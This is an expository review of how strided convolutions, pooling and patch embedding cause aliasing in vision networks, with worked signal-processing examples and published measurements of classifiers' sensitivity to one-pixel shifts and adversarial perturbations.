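# Aliasing from strided downsampling in vision networks, and its part in their sensitivity to small shifts and adversarial perturbations

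## Background: sampling, aliasing, convolutional networks and adversarial perturbations

Aliasing is the distortion that occurs when the samples of a signal are too far apart to capture its fine detail. That detail appears in the samples as a coarser pattern that was not in the original, and the samples alone are not enough to distinguish it from a real pattern. For example, a wheel in a film can appear to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second to follow the spokes.

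Convolutional neural networks were the standard tool for recognising objects in photographs for most of the 2010s. They pass an image through many layers and downsample it at several points, keeping only every second value in each direction. The textbook precaution is to blur before downsampling. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, observed that most modern networks omit this step, and linked the omission to the fact that shifting an image by an amount too small to matter to a viewer can change the label the network assigns. Other researchers have asked whether the same omission helps an attacker who deliberately alters the pixels.

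### Spatial frequency and the sampling theorem

A row of pixels is a list of brightness values, and any such list can be written as a sum of waves. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes per pixel. A pattern that repeats every ten pixels has a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel. Stripes that alternate between black and white at every pixel have a frequency of 0.5, the highest the grid can represent. Broad shading consists of low frequencies, while sharp edges, hair and grass have substantial high-frequency content. The Fourier transform computes the amplitude and phase of each wave from the list of values, and its output is the signal's spectrum. In a two-dimensional image each wave has both a horizontal and a vertical frequency, but one dimension is enough for most of the argument.

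The sampling theorem states that if a signal contains no frequencies above W cycles per second, samples spaced 1/(2W) seconds apart determine it completely. Shannon (1949) proved it in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, noting that it was already common knowledge among communication engineers. Intuitively, such a signal cannot change much in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency. The proof shows that the samples are the coefficients of a Fourier series for the spectrum, so they determine the spectrum and therefore the signal.

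The theorem also implies that a given sampling rate can capture only frequencies below half that rate, a bound called the Nyquist limit. A compact disc holds 44,100 samples per second, so it carries sound up to 22,050 cycles per second. Course notes on astronomical detectors from the University of Sheffield state the same rule in terms of size, requiring pixels no larger than x/2 micrometres when the smallest feature in an image measures x micrometres. Frequencies should stay strictly below the limit because the samples of a wave exactly at the limit may all fall where it crosses zero and record nothing.

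### Subsampling and the folding formula

Subsampling means keeping only every s-th sample. This lowers the sampling rate and therefore the Nyquist limit. After subsampling by two, the new grid can represent only frequencies below 0.25 cycles per original pixel.

Take a wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel and keep every second pixel. Each new sample now spans two old pixels, so the wave completes 0.8 cycles per new sample. That is above the limit of 0.5, and on the new grid a wave of 0.8 cycles per sample takes exactly the same values as one of 0.2, because going 0.8 of the way round a circle lands on the same spot as going 0.2 of the way round in the other direction. A frequency of 0.2 cycles per new sample is 0.1 cycles per original pixel. A fine ripple that repeats every two and a half pixels has become a broad swell that repeats every ten. The values of the two waves, rounded, make this concrete:

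| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Wave of 0.1 cycles per pixel | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 |

The waves are equal at every even pixel and have opposite signs at every odd one. Subsampling by two discards the odd pixels, so the waves can no longer be told apart.

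The general rule is the folding formula. Write X(f) for the spectrum of the original row, with f in cycles per sample, and Y(f) for the spectrum after subsampling by two. Then

Y(f) = ½[X(f/2) + X(f/2 + ½)].

This result follows in two steps. The first sets the odd samples to zero instead of removing them, which multiplies the n-th sample by ½[1 + (−1)ⁿ]. The 1 leaves the spectrum where it was, while the factor (−1)ⁿ, a wave of half a cycle per pixel, adds a second copy shifted by ½. The second step removes the zeroed samples. This doubles every frequency, so whatever appears at f on the new grid came from f/2 on the old one.

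The first term in the bracket is the part of the signal that the coarse grid can represent correctly. The second term is the alias, which adds the upper half of the old spectrum to the lower half. For the wave above, the new frequency 0.2 combines X(0.1) and X(0.6). Spectra of sampled signals repeat with period 1, so X(0.6) equals X(−0.4), and a cosine of 0.4 cycles per pixel has half its strength at −0.4. When the input moves by a pixel, the alias term changes differently from the first term, and this difference is the source of the sensitivity to shifts.

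The same pattern holds for other factors. The online signal-processing text *Downsampling* shows that downsampling by any whole number D makes D shifted copies of the spectrum overlap, and Smith (2007), in *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)*, proves this for signals of finite length. Aliasing is worse in images than in single rows because the spectrum folds in both directions at once. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give the two-dimensional formula. When an image loses every second row and column, each entry in the new spectrum is the average of four entries in the old one, only one of which belongs at that frequency. They illustrate this with four visibly different ripple patterns that become identical after subsampling by two.

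A low-pass filter, one that keeps slow variation and weakens or removes fast variation, prevents this if it comes first. The reason lies in a standard result that Fleet and Jepson (2004), in *Linear Filters, Sampling, & Fourier Analysis*, prove in their lecture notes: filtering a signal multiplies its spectrum, frequency by frequency, by the filter's own response H(f). With the filter in place the formula becomes

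Y(f) = ½[H(f/2)X(f/2) + H(f/2 + ½)X(f/2 + ½)].

An ideal filter has H equal to 1 below 0.25 cycles per pixel and 0 from there up, so the second term vanishes and the first passes unchanged. The fine detail is still lost, but it no longer appears as a false lower frequency. The filter has to come before subsampling, because subsampling merges the true component and its alias into a single number, and no later filter can separate the two.

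Practical filters are gentler than the ideal. A simple one replaces each pixel by a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. Its response works out at cos²(πf), which is about 0.10 for the wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel and about 0.90 for the wave of 0.1. So this small blur cuts the false swell to a tenth of its strength, at the price of a tenth of any genuine swell at the same frequency. (The optics of the eye also blur an image before the receptors sample it.)

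### The layers of a convolutional network

The basic operation in these networks is convolution. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe it as a small grid of weights, the kernel, that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, which shows how strongly the image matches the kernel's pattern at each position. Since the weights are the same everywhere, a kernel that responds to a vertical edge will respond to one in any part of the image. A layer usually has many kernels and so produces many feature maps, also called channels. In deeper layers, each kernel spans all the feature maps of the previous layer. The network learns the kernels' weights during training.

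An activation function follows the convolution and acts on each number in its output separately. The usual choice is the ReLU, which adds a learned offset b to the number y and replaces any negative result with zero, giving max{0, y + b}. Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution.

The stride is the distance the kernel moves at each step. On an image 224 pixels wide, with a border of zeros one pixel thick, a 3×3 kernel produces a feature map 224 wide at stride 1 and 112 wide at stride 2. In general, an input of width i, with kernel width k, border p and stride s, gives an output of width ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. Dumoulin and Visin point out that moving the kernel in steps of two gives the same result as moving it in steps of one and keeping every other output. A strided convolution is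 therefore equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by subsampling, and the folding formula applies to it directly. Software never computes the outputs it would discard, but this does not change the ones it keeps.

Pooling layers also slide a window over a feature map, but they summarise its contents by a fixed rule. Max pooling takes the largest value in the window and average pooling takes the mean, so for a window holding 1, 2, 3 and 6, max pooling gives 6 and average pooling gives 3. The usual setting is a 2×2 window with stride 2. Zhang splits pooling in the same way as convolution, treating max pooling as a maximum evaluated at every position, followed by subsampling. Average pooling is a crude blur followed by subsampling, so it contains a weak low-pass filter, whereas max pooling contains none. *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (2021) adds that max pooling differs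 from plain striding because the position of the surviving sample within each window depends on the signal.

Early convolutional networks, from around 1990, used average pooling, the one common downsampling layer that has a built-in blur. Max pooling replaced it because it gave better accuracy, and strided convolutions later did much of the downsampling in designs such as the ResNet family. Average pooling therefore became less common for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

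Many networks have a global average pooling layer near the end, which reduces each feature map to its mean. This leaves one number per channel, with no record of where in the map each value was. The network computes its final classification from these numbers.

One reason networks discard samples is to reduce computation. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) explains that stride 2 halves both height and width, which leaves roughly a quarter of the pixels in each channel and reduces the work of every later layer accordingly. VGG, a widely used network of the mid-2010s, has five max-pooling layers of stride 2, which shrink a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid, from 50,176 positions to 49. A network can run without any striding, but according to Zhang this takes a very large amount of computation and memory.

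The other reason for striding is that it helps deep layers draw on more of the image. Each number in a feature map depends on a limited patch of the original image, its receptive field, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* notes that striding makes this patch grow faster from layer to layer. Two successive 3×3 convolutions cover a patch of 5×5 pixels if the first has stride 1, and 7×7 if it has stride 2. Deep layers need wide patches because a few pixels of fur aren't enough to recognise a dog.

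Textbooks often give a third reason, that pooling makes a network tolerant of small movements in the image. Dumoulin and Visin state this as fact, but the work on aliasing has put it in doubt. Testing the claim requires more exact language.

### Equivariance, invariance and two kinds of shift

A function F is shift-equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the corresponding amount: F(Shift(X)) = Shift(F(X)). It is shift-invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged: F(Shift(X)) = F(X). The first property suits the inner layers of a network, where the feature maps should move along with the object. The second suits the final answer, since a cat two pixels to the left is still a cat. (Signal-processing texts, Fleet and Jepson among them, call a filter "shift-invariant" when it has the property here called equivariance.)

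Convolution at stride 1 is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the border, and so is an activation function applied identically at every position. Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that if every layer is equivariant and the last step is global average pooling, the output is invariant to the object's position, because moving the entries of a feature map does not change their mean. The argument holds for any image, including kinds that were absent from the training data, but it assumes that no layer subsamples.

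Image borders complicate the measurement of sensitivity to shifts. When a picture moves one pixel to the right, a column drops off one side and something has to fill the gap on the other. In a circular shift, the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so nothing is lost. Fleet and Jepson show that a filter which wraps around in the same way commutes exactly with such shifts, but that this no longer holds if the filter pads with zeros and trims the result. Real photographs, however, do not wrap around. In a crop shift, the experimenter cuts a window out of a larger image and then moves the window by a pixel. This is closer to what happens when a camera moves, but the two crops differ slightly in content, so a change in the network's output might be partly due to the new pixels at the edge.

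Zhang uses circular shifts for CIFAR-10 (32×32 images in ten classes), so that any failure of equivariance must come from the network. For ImageNet (1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes), Zhang uses crop shifts, which match how people normally train and test on it.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker searches for this change separately for each image, among all changes below some size. A one-pixel shift chosen by a fixed protocol is therefore not an adversarial perturbation. Azulay and Weiss stress that they use the same shifts for all images and do not search for one that will fool the network.

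There are two common ways to measure that size. If v is the list of changes to the pixel values, its L-infinity size is the largest single change, max|vᵢ|, and its L2 size is its ordinary length, √(Σvᵢ²). With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a typical L-infinity limit is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit allows every value to change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. An L2 limit restricts the combined change across all values. On a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one value by half the range, or all of them by a little over two steps each.

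Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, changing every value by the full limit in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the result back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. For example, Ribeiro and Schön use 100 steps of at most 2.5/100 of the limit each. AutoAttack is a standard set of four strong attacks with fixed settings, and one of the attacks uses no gradients. Researchers use it for evaluation because some defences only make the gradient uninformative, which defeats FGSM and PGD without making the model safer.

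Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy when a particular attack may alter the inputs within a set limit. A robust accuracy figure means little unless both the attack and the limit are stated, and it is only an upper bound because a stronger attack may lower it.

Adversarial training is the main defence. Each training step perturbs a batch of images to make the current model misclassify them, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the perturbed images correctly. This is slow with PGD, because ten attack steps add ten gradient computations to every weight update. FGSM adds only one, but a model trained against a one-step attack does not always withstand a many-step one.

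## How striding and pooling break shift equivariance

A strided layer consists of a dense operation (a convolution, maximum or average evaluated at every position) followed by subsampling. The dense operation is shift-equivariant apart from border effects, so only the subsampling can break the layer's equivariance. When the input shifts by one pixel, samples at odd positions move to even ones, so a stride-2 layer keeps a different half of the data.

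### Two small examples

Zhang applies max pooling with window 2 and stride 2 to the row [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1]. The four windows contain (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the output is [0, 1, 0, 1]. After a circular shift of one place, every window contains one 0 and one 1, so the stripes disappear from the output, which becomes [1, 1, 1, 1].

Taking the maximum at every position gives the dense row [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1]. Its even positions (counting from zero) hold [0, 1, 0, 1] and its odd positions hold [1, 1, 1, 1]. The dense row already contains both outputs, and the shift only determines which one subsampling keeps. Blurring the dense row before subsampling makes the two outputs more similar.

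Strided convolutions behave in the same way. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, apply the kernel [1, 0, 1] to the row [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0] and to shifted copies of it:

| Shift of the input | Output at stride 1 | Output at stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| One place | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 |
| Two places | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 |

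At stride 1, shifting the input moves the output pattern 1, 2, 1, 2 without changing its values. Stride 2 keeps only every other value, so the output contains either two 1s or two 2s, depending on the input's position. If it contains two 1s, shifting the input by two places gives the same two 1s, moved one place along the output.

### Why the alias changes sign

The folding formula explains both examples. Let X(f) be the spectrum of the dense row, just before subsampling by two. Moving a row one pixel to the right multiplies its spectrum at each frequency f by the phase factor e^(−2πif). The folding formula evaluates the spectrum at f/2 and at f/2 + ½, where this factor equals e^(−πif) and −e^(−πif) respectively, since e^(−πi) = −1. The spectrum after subsampling was

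Y(f) = ½[X(f/2) + X(f/2 + ½)],

and after the shift it becomes

Y′(f) = ½e^(−πif)[X(f/2) − X(f/2 + ½)].

The common factor e^(−πif) is a shift of half a sample on the coarse grid, which is correct because one original pixel is half the new spacing. If the alias term X(f/2 + ½) is zero, the coarse samples before and after the shift describe the same smooth curve, moved by half a sample. The individual values differ, but interpolation can recover one set from the other. If the alias term is not zero, it changes sign relative to the true term, and the output differs from a clean half-sample shift by twice the alias.

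In the max-pooling example, the dense row [0, 1, 1, 1, …] is the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave of 0.25 cycles per pixel with amplitude 0.5, and a wave of 0.5 cycles per pixel with amplitude 0.25. The second wave alternates between −0.25 and +0.25. Subsampling keeps only one of these values, so the wave becomes a constant, and the output's mean is either 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 or 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The first wave, at 0.25 cycles per pixel, lies on the new Nyquist limit. It produces the output's stripes when sampled at even positions, but it is zero at every odd position, so sampling there removes the stripes.

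The sign change also makes aliased patterns move incorrectly. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, point out that aliasing makes a component shift by the wrong amount, sometimes in the opposite direction. Wheels in films can appear to turn backwards for the same reason. When the ripple of 0.4 cycles per pixel moves one pixel to the right, the false swell of 0.1 that replaces it moves four pixels to the left, whereas a genuine swell would move one pixel to the right.

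A larger stride s produces s − 1 alias terms in each direction. A one-pixel shift rotates the phase of the j-th term by an extra j/s of a full turn, so the terms return to their original relative phases only after a shift of s pixels.

### Shiftability and global average pooling

A subsampled feature map cannot shift exactly with its input, because the input can move by one pixel but the map can only move by whole samples, which are more than one pixel apart. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues made this point about wavelet transforms in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (1992). These transforms split a signal into bands of coarse and fine detail and subsample each band. They took a signal whose transform had a single non-zero coefficient and shifted the signal by one sample, which spread its power across several coefficients and bands.

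They proposed a weaker requirement, shiftability. A subsampled response is shiftable if its value at any position, including those between the retained samples, is a weighted sum of the retained samples, with weights that depend on the position but not on the signal. This is possible exactly when the subsampling causes no aliasing. Simoncelli and colleagues also proved that a linear transform is shiftable if and only if the sum of its squared samples stays constant under shifts for every input. In the max-pooling example, the sum of squares goes from 2 to 4.

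Shiftability matters for classifiers because many of them end in global average pooling. Azulay and Weiss proved that averaging a shiftable feature map gives a shift-invariant result. Write r(x) for the dense response at position x and xᵢ for the positions that survive subsampling. Shiftability means that r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ)r(xᵢ) for some fixed interpolating function B. Summing over all positions gives

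Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the sum of B over all positions, which is the same for every sample. Moving the image moves the dense response without altering its sum, so the left side stays constant. The sum of the retained samples must then stay constant too, and so must their average. The result extends to images whose parts move by different amounts, as long as each feature's response and receptive field lie within a region that moves as one piece.

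Their example is a unit that detects part of an object and responds only when that part is exactly at the centre of its receptive field, so the feature map contains a single spike. Subsampling with a stride of 2 keeps the spike if the part is centred on an even pixel and drops it if the part is centred on an odd one, so the global sum is 1 or 0. A detector with a broader response can avoid this. If its output is [½, 1, ½] around the part, subsampling keeps either the 1 or the two halves, and the sum is 1 either way.

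This broader response still contains some frequencies above the new Nyquist limit, so it isn't strictly shiftable. The sum is nevertheless safe, because it depends on very little of the spectrum. Setting f = 0 in the folding formula gives the sum of the retained samples, which is ½[X(0) + X(½)] before a one-pixel shift and ½[X(0) − X(½)] after it. For Zhang's dense row, X(0) is 6 and X(½) is −2, which gives sums of 2 and 4. If a network averaged the output of a linear layer with stride 2 directly, the only wave that could disturb the result would be the one that alternates at every pixel. Every other alias lands on a non-zero frequency, where its samples add up to zero. (In two dimensions there are three such waves, which alternate by column, by row, or in a checkerboard.)

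Networks normally apply more activation functions before the final average, and these make the other aliases matter. Take the row [2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0], which is the sum of a wave of 1/8 cycle per pixel and one of 3/8. Its even samples are [2, 0, −2, 0] and its odd samples are all zero, so both sums are zero and X(½) is zero as well. A ReLU with no offset removes the −2, and the sums become 2 and 0. The 3/8 wave had folded onto the 1/8 wave, reinforcing it on the even positions and cancelling it on the odd ones. The plain sum could not register this difference, but the ReLU responds to individual values and so turns it into a change in the mean. (Activation functions also create new high frequencies of their own.)

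Azulay and Weiss looked for these effects in the feature maps of three trained networks as an object moved vertically. The response in VGG16's last convolutional layer was blurred, and its global sum seemed to stay constant for the image they show. The other two networks, which are newer, had sharper responses, and their final layers responded strongly when the object was at one position and not at all when it was at another.

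### Periodic equivariance

Some shifts are harmless. If the input to a stride-2 layer moves by two pixels, the same samples survive and the output moves by exactly one. Zhang calls this periodic-N equivariance, meaning that equivariance holds for shifts that are multiples of N, here with N = 2. (Mouton and colleagues use the word "shiftability" for this property, which is different from the shiftability of Simoncelli and colleagues.)

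Strides multiply through a network. When the input to a stride-2 layer shifts by two pixels, its output shifts by one. With two such layers, the input therefore has to shift by four pixels for the final output to shift by exactly one, and with five it has to shift by 32. The ImageNet classifiers in Zhang's tests (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet-v2) combine max pooling, average pooling and strided convolution in different proportions, but the strides multiply to 32 in all five.

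Exact equivariance is guaranteed only when the shift is a multiple of the total stride both horizontally and vertically. With a total stride of 32, this is true of one shift in 32² = 1,024, ignoring border effects. InceptionResNetV2 has a total stride of 60, according to Azulay and Weiss, so the proportion falls to one in 3,600. Other shifts may leave the output unchanged, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

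Zhang measured the loss of shift equivariance layer by layer in a 13-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies of the training images. The network has five blocks of convolutions, each followed by max pooling with stride 2. For every possible circular shift, Zhang compared the features of the shifted image with the shifted features of the original, using cosine distance, which is zero when two sets of features point in the same direction. Zhang split each pooling layer into its dense maximum and its subsampling to locate the loss.

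The distance was zero in every layer up to and including the first dense maximum. It became positive at the first subsampling step, except for shifts that were even in both directions. Each later subsampling step doubled the spacing between the shifts that kept the distance at zero. After the fifth step, the feature map was a single position and the spacing was 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image, so the only circular shift guaranteed to keep the distance at zero is one that returns the image to its original position.

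Mouton and colleagues argue that stride can also help with invariance. If a network ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position, its output changes when the feature map shifts, even if that map is perfectly equivariant. Subsampling by a factor of s makes the shift s times smaller. The benefit depends on neighbouring values being similar enough that it hardly matters which ones are kept. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to ten pixels, measuring the cosine similarity between outputs before and after the shift. With 2×2 max-pooling windows, similarity was 0.630 without subsampling and 0.610 with a total subsampling factor of 8. With 5×5 windows, it rose from 0.618 to 0.791. Larger windows improved invariance but made the networks generalise less well.

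### How the layer types compare

The amount of aliasing depends on how much high-frequency content reaches the subsampling step, and so on what comes just before it:

| Layer | Typical window and stride | Low-pass filtering before subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 2×2, stride 2 | Fixed but weak |
| Strided convolution | 3×3 or 7×7, stride 2 | Possible, if training produces it |
| Max pooling | 2×2 or 3×3, stride 2 | None |
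| Strided skip connection | 1×1, stride 2 | Impossible |
| Patch embedding | 14×14 or 16×16, stride 14 or 16 | Possible, but it would remove most of the detail |

Average pooling over two neighbours multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency f by cos(πf), which leaves 31% at 0.4 cycles per pixel and nothing at 0.5. On Zhang's row, average pooling gives [0, 1, 0, 1] before the shift and [½, ½, ½, ½] after it. The stripes still disappear, but the mean stays the same. Simoncelli and colleagues used a box-shaped kernel of this kind, sampled once per window, as an example of a transform that is not shiftable, because the kernel's spectrum extends to arbitrarily high frequencies. Weak filtering is still better than none. In a DenseNet that Zhang trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies of the training images, two shifted versions of an image received the same label 94.8% of the time with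 average pooling and 91.5% with plain subsampling.

Max pooling has no built-in blur and can add high frequencies. Zhang's original row contains no wave at 0.5 cycles per pixel, but taking the maximum introduced one, which changed the output's mean. Plain subsampling of that row would have kept the stripes and the mean at either position.

How much a strided convolution aliases depends on its learned weights. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) note in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* that a wider kernel can approximate a sharper low-pass filter, and that several small convolutions in a row can act as a wide one. The filtering has to happen after the last operation that creates or reintroduces high frequencies. The 7×7 convolution at the start of a ResNet is easily wide enough to do this filtering.

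Strided skip connections in ResNets usually cannot filter out high frequencies before downsampling. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, so where a block halves the feature map's height and width, the skip path must do the same to its copy of the input. It normally uses a 1×1 convolution with stride 2, which reads only one position in four. The kernel combines channels but not neighbouring pixels, so it scales all spatial frequencies equally.

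To see which of these layers matter most, Vasconcelos and colleagues inserted a fixed three-pixel-wide blur at different places in a ResNet-50 and retrained it on ImageNet. The unmodified network reached 76.49% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 77.15% with the blur in the strided skip connections, 76.88% with it in the main path of the strided blocks, and 76.56% with it at the max-pooling layer. It fell to 76.10% with the blur at the 7×7 convolution and to 73.91% with it in all convolutional layers at once. This ranking fits the kernel sizes, but accuracy is an indirect measure of aliasing, and a blur also changes how gradients flow during training.

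The skip connections do not always matter this much. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) reports that, on flower photographs, blurring before the three strided skip convolutions of a ResNet-18 did not significantly change its accuracy. The same change raised the accuracy of a network with fixed 3×3 filters from 72.4% to 80.7%. This may be because an ordinary ResNet can recover through its main path what the skip path loses, whereas the network with fixed filters relies on its skip paths. In an image of two white lines, for example, a 1×1 skip convolution at stride 2 misses one line entirely, while 3×3 kernels often catch both.

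Aliasing persists after training. Ribeiro and Schön examined all seven places where a trained ResNet-34 downsamples, in its strided convolutions, max pooling and skip paths. They compared the spectra just before and after subsampling, ignoring contributions smaller than a tenth of the largest entry. About half of the frequency components contained aliased content, usually several frequencies mixed together. This share was higher in the deeper layers and almost identical for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

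Aliasing in individual channels therefore does not necessarily destroy the information a network needs. Ribeiro and Schön also trained a smaller ResNet to identify the frequency of ripple patterns, a task that aliasing should make very hard. It reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of its components were aliased. They suggest that the channels carry overlapping information, which later layers can use to distinguish frequencies that look the same within a single channel.

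### Patch embedding in vision transformers

Vision transformers downsample much more abruptly. They cut the image into square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes this patch embedding as a convolution whose kernel width and stride both equal the patch width. At stride 16, the Nyquist limit is 1/32 cycle per pixel, so any wave with a period under 32 pixels aliases unless the kernel suppresses it. Each entry of the new spectrum combines 256 entries of the old one, compared with four at stride 2.

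A 16×16 kernel is large enough to act as a low-pass filter, but Michaeli and Soudry point out that one strong enough to prevent the aliasing would remove most of the fine detail. The embedding instead uses many channels, which can preserve that detail. A 16×16 colour patch contains 768 values, and tokens commonly have 768 numbers, enough in principle to preserve them all. But when the image shifts by one pixel, the contents of each patch change, so the tokens change rather than shift with the image.

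Shifting an image by exactly one patch moves each patch's contents to the neighboring token, but the network may still not be equivariant. Vision transformers usually add a positional encoding to each token to mark its place in the image. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies this encoding as another source of the failure, because an absolute encoding stays fixed when the image moves.

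Gruver and colleagues calculated how fast a network's output departs from equivariance as the image starts to move, allowing shifts of a fraction of a pixel, and used the chain rule to divide the error among the layers. In vision transformers, the patch embedding contributed the most. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and activation functions. Across 410 trained classifiers, though, they found no significant difference between the two families at equal accuracy. Larger models, more data and better training recipes all reduced the error, so a heavily aliased first layer does not by itself make the whole network unusually sensitive.

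The position of the patch grid still affects recent models. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran the general-purpose vision transformers DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the grid at four offsets, then realigned and averaged the outputs. This improved every task tested without retraining. When DINOv3 labelled the pixels of street scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.90 to 53.53. Averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.22, so choosing the offsets to suit the patch grid accounted for about half of the gain. The improvement was larger when DINOv2 matched points between two pictures of the same scene, with accuracy rising from 24.43% to 28.18%.

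## How often trained networks change their answer after a one-pixel shift

A network's strides determine which shifts are certain to leave its answer unchanged. Experimenters have to measure how often other shifts change the answer, because a shift can alter every feature map slightly and still leave the same class with the highest score. The frequency depends on the network, the image and how the experimenter shifts the image.

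### Measurements on ImageNet classifiers

Azulay and Weiss published an early systematic set of measurements in a paper first circulated in 2018 and revised in 2019. They tested six networks trained on ImageNet, three from the Keras software library and three from PyTorch, on 1,000 randomly chosen images from outside the training set. They made a second version of each image that differed by one pixel and counted how often each network's top answer changed. They also recorded how much the probability of the original answer changed, because a different top answer might only mean that two classes were almost tied.

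They made the one-pixel change in four ways. The crop protocol cuts a random square out of the photograph and resizes it to the network's input size, as is usual in training, then repeats this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. The black-background protocol shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels long, places it at random in a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and moves it by one pixel. Another version fills the frame with colours averaged from nearby parts of the photograph, which softens the border. The last protocol keeps the small photograph in place and enlarges it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

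Each protocol has a drawback. Moving a crop changes the content at its edges. Moving a small photograph within a frame preserves all of its content, but the result looks unlike the photographs the network trained on. The rates differ accordingly:

| Network | Library | Answer changed, ordinary crop | Answer changed, small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
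| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |

The paper's headline figure of 30% corresponds to the bottom right of this table. Ordinary crops are much closer to how people use these networks, and on those the PyTorch models changed their answer for about one image in sixteen. Some changes occurred even when the top two answers were not nearly tied. In the PyTorch ResNet50, the shift changed the probability of the original answer by an average of 4 percentage points on crops and 8.6 on black backgrounds.

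The two versions of ResNet50 have the same total stride, but one changed its answer on crops more than twice as often as the other. The rate must therefore depend on details of implementation and training as well as on total stride.

Azulay and Weiss then varied the size of the photograph within the frame. When it nearly filled the frame, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time. At 100 pixels, the rate rose to about 30% for the newer networks. This suggested that the unfamiliar size of the objects, rather than the frame, caused most of the extra sensitivity.

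### Photographer's bias

Networks normally train on random crops, so a training photograph is as likely to appear at one position as at a position one pixel away, but the networks do not learn shift invariance from this. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the training loss, which rewards invariance only on the training photographs. A network can minimize the loss by giving stable answers to those photographs and others like them, without becoming invariant to shifts of an arbitrary picture.

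Photographers tend to frame a subject in the same way, so the training photographs cover a narrow range of views. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all were centred close-ups of the face. They also found strong bias in the position and size of objects across the dataset. A picture of a terrier taken from across a room is therefore unlike the pictures the network was trained on, even though many of those show terriers.

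To test this idea, they gave each of 1,000 centre-cropped images a typicality score. The score was the average correlation between the image's features in ResNet50's global average pooling layer and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. For the most typical images, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer. For the least typical, the rate approached 30%, even though every image went through the ordinary crop protocol. Three networks showed the same pattern.

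This is a correlation, and unusual pictures are also harder to classify, so their top two classes may be closer together. Azulay and Weiss also found that one network's confidence in an image predicted how stable other networks would be on it, but apparently less well than typicality did.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared three ResNet50s, one trained on unaltered images, one on images randomly shrunk and moved around a black background, and one on images randomly enlarged and cropped. Augmentation made a network more stable to shifts mainly within the range of image sizes it had trained on. The network trained on shrunken images learned to ignore shifts of small pictures on black, but this stability did not carry over to enlarged crops.

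Azulay and Weiss trained two small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and, as a control, one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy. When tested on resized images against a black background, which neither had seen in training, only the network without subsampling was exactly invariant to shifts.

Photographer's bias is therefore compatible with aliasing as an explanation. The network without subsampling was as stable on unfamiliar pictures as on familiar ones. Subsampling lets the answer depend on position, and training then reduces that dependence only for familiar pictures.

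Another of their experiments, which fits this account, measured stability at different depths by training new classifiers on the intermediate layers of existing networks. Classifiers that used early layers changed their answer after less than 5% of one-pixel crop shifts, and the rate rose with depth. Deeper layers come after more subsampling steps but also more activation functions, so the rise cannot be attributed to subsampling alone.

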